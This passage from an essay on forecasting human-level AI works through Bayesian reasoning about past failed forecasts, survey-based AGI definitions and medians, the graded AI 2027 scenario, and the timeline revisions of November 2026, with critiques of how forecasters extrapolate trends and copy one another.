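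This is mainly a warning about investment. To judge whether human-level AI will arrive, we should compare it with molecular manufacturing, and the two differ greatly. Nobody in 2000 could buy even a bad assembler, whereas AI companies already sell systems that do part of the work forecasters expect AI to take over. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025. Researchers can also measure successive AI systems on the same tasks, which they could not do with assemblers.

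A good reply is that nanotechnology's budgets, patent applications and sales were rising too, and an enthusiast in 2005 could have found this encouraging. But these figures all measured nanoscale technology, which could grow whether or not anyone built an assembler. The number of reactions that a microscope could carry out was more relevant, and it hardly changed.

AI revenue is weak evidence for the same reason, since a company could earn a lot from programs that never do a scientist's whole job. Tests of capability are more relevant, but they may overstate what AI can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that a test usually needs answers that a computer can mark, so it favours tidier tasks than people do at work. He used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At OpenAI, the length of real task that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more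 slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implied. If he is right, forecasters have been extending a curve that is too steep, but unlike the nanotechnology sales figures, it still tracks something close to what they are predicting.

### What a failed forecast does to the odds

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much the old failures should matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance of human-level AI within five years. If it really is that near, she thinks there is a 90% chance that well-known people will be making bold forecasts about it. If it isn't, she still puts that chance at 80%, because the subject attracts optimists. She then hears some bold forecasts. By Bayes' rule, her new probability is

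(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.81 ≈ 11%

The forecasts have barely changed her mind, because she would probably have heard them even if AI were not near. She multiplies her odds by the ratio of the two chances, 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If bold forecasts appeared only 20% of the time when AI was not near, the ratio would be 4.5 and her probability would rise to 33%.

Now suppose she started out trusting the forecasters, with a ratio of 4.5, and then learned about the failed forecasts of 2000. If she lowers the ratio to 1.125, her probability falls from 33% to 11%, close to the 10% she would have given without any forecast. To go below 10%, she would have to believe that bold forecasts are more common when the technology is far away, and the record gives her no reason to think so. Human-level AI did not arrive by 2010, which is evidence about how hard it is to build, but she would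 have that evidence even if nobody had forecast 2010.

She should treat confident sceptics in the same way, since they also speak up whether or not AI is near.

Direct evidence can matter far more. Suppose she learns that AI now does a substantial share of AI research, and thinks this is five times as likely if human-level AI is near as if it is not. Her odds become 1/9 × 1.125 × 5 = 0.625, a probability of 38%, and nearly all of the increase comes from what she learned about AI research.

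The calculation also shows the danger of counting copied forecasts as independent. If twenty forecasters had reached their views independently, the ratio would be 1.125²⁰, or about 10.5, and her probability would rise to 54%. If nineteen of them had copied the first, her probability would stay at 11%.

### Medians, resolution rules and grades

Forecasters now state much more carefully what would prove them wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel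 agree that it exists.

The median expert, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median, on the same assumption, was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% of one half), rising to 50% only in the late 2050s.

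The panel also answers questions that resolve quickly. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success on METR's test, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent test results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The long-range dates may therefore also be too late, though good predictions about tests would not guarantee good predictions about AGI.

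A precise rule can still confuse people. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of its panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030. It first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. These are different, because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. Readers spotted the mistake and the Institute corrected its wording, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

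Metaculus, a public forecasting website, defines AGI in its questions by lists of tests rather than a panel's opinion. To count as "weakly general", a system must pass several tests, including exploring the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the harder question, it must also be able to direct a robot to assemble a model car. In July 2026, Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for the first question, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the second, from about 1,900.

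The most detailed recent forecast is Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a scenario running from 2025 to superintelligence in late 2027. In early 2026 two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, graded what it had predicted for 2025. Some of their results were:

| | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
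| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario, and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. A simple average of all 15 would have given 75%. They also admitted that their original graph of task lengths contained an error. Actual progress matched the corrected curve but was only 66% as fast as the published one. The forecast should be judged by the published curve, because that is the one readers saw.

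Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% in a note added in July. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put the figure at 70–90%. This time they left out some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, on which the scenario had been too optimistic. Using newer data is reasonable, but this means we can't read the rise simply as a better record. They also listed new misses; for example, China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

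Other people now check forecasts as well:

- State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.
- Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a public survey. The respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 81%, but they predicted only about half of the AI companies' revenue.
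- A forum member scored *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027, after two years. The scorer marked as wrong its claim that secret methods would give American companies a lasting lead, and left the AGI date open.

Two of these three are self-assessments or informal, and none covers a long enough period to show who can predict when human-level AI will arrive. They do show forecasters publishing their own errors, which was much rarer in 2000.

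### The forecasts of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in earlier years (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because of help from AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

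They estimate that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The model apparently underestimated the pace of progress in 2026, after the scenario had overestimated it for 2025.

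Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company removed the most important data from the published version for commercial reasons. It also quotes Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, as seeing a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Most people in his circle think such dangers are more likely years away.

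Others disagreed about what the report implied. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely accepted METR's findings, but then argued that Anthropic may have sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments. He also argued that even AI that fully automates AI research might lack the data to master other fields, a step METR had not studied. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought many people were only now catching up with evidence they should have accepted months before.

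| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Tadepalli | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Unlikely in 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 |
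| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 |

Different definitions don't explain the gap between the first row and the last. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would easily meet the Institute's standard of ability for AGI, so it should arrive no earlier than AGI, apart from price and public release. Yet the Institute's experts give AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. Part of the gap may be because they answered before the autumn's news.

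A single date also leaves out a lot of uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters. All five had moved their dates earlier in recent years, and none seemed especially reliable.

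### Habits that remain

The AI 2027 scenario has the same problem as Yudkowsky's target of 2010, because its most quotable date was not quite its authors' forecast. They wrote in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that a detailed story is worth telling even if that particular version is unlikely. This is a fair defence of scenarios, but many readers will remember only the year in the title.

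Forecasters still extend trends, although the trends have improved. The simplest method in the August update starts from Kokotajlo's estimate that AI makes programmers 2 times as fast. He assumed that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that AI could replace a company's programmers when the speed-up reaches 20 times. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If the speed-up in August was only 1.2 times, the date moves to about May 2029, and if it was 4 times, as Anthropic's staff reported, to about September 2027. As with Moravec's brain estimates, a large error in the starting figure moves the date only slightly. The riskier assumptions are that the doubling will continue and that 20 times is enough.

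These forecasters also influence one another, as Drexler's admirers did. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because he respected the opinions of Lifland and another researcher. He was struck that three methods gave similar dates, but the same few people had chosen the inputs to all three. AI Futures Project acknowledges that these people may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

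The AI Futures Project still changes its dates quickly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. But the group had moved its dates later during 2025, so it has revised them in both directions, whereas the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology only postponed its dates.

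As in 2000, some of the people giving the earliest dates are also asking for urgent action. Lifland and colleagues used their November forecast to call for a pause in frontier AI development. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors. If companies or governments do pause, the forecast will be hard to score, because Lifland and colleagues assumed that nobody would slow down on purpose.
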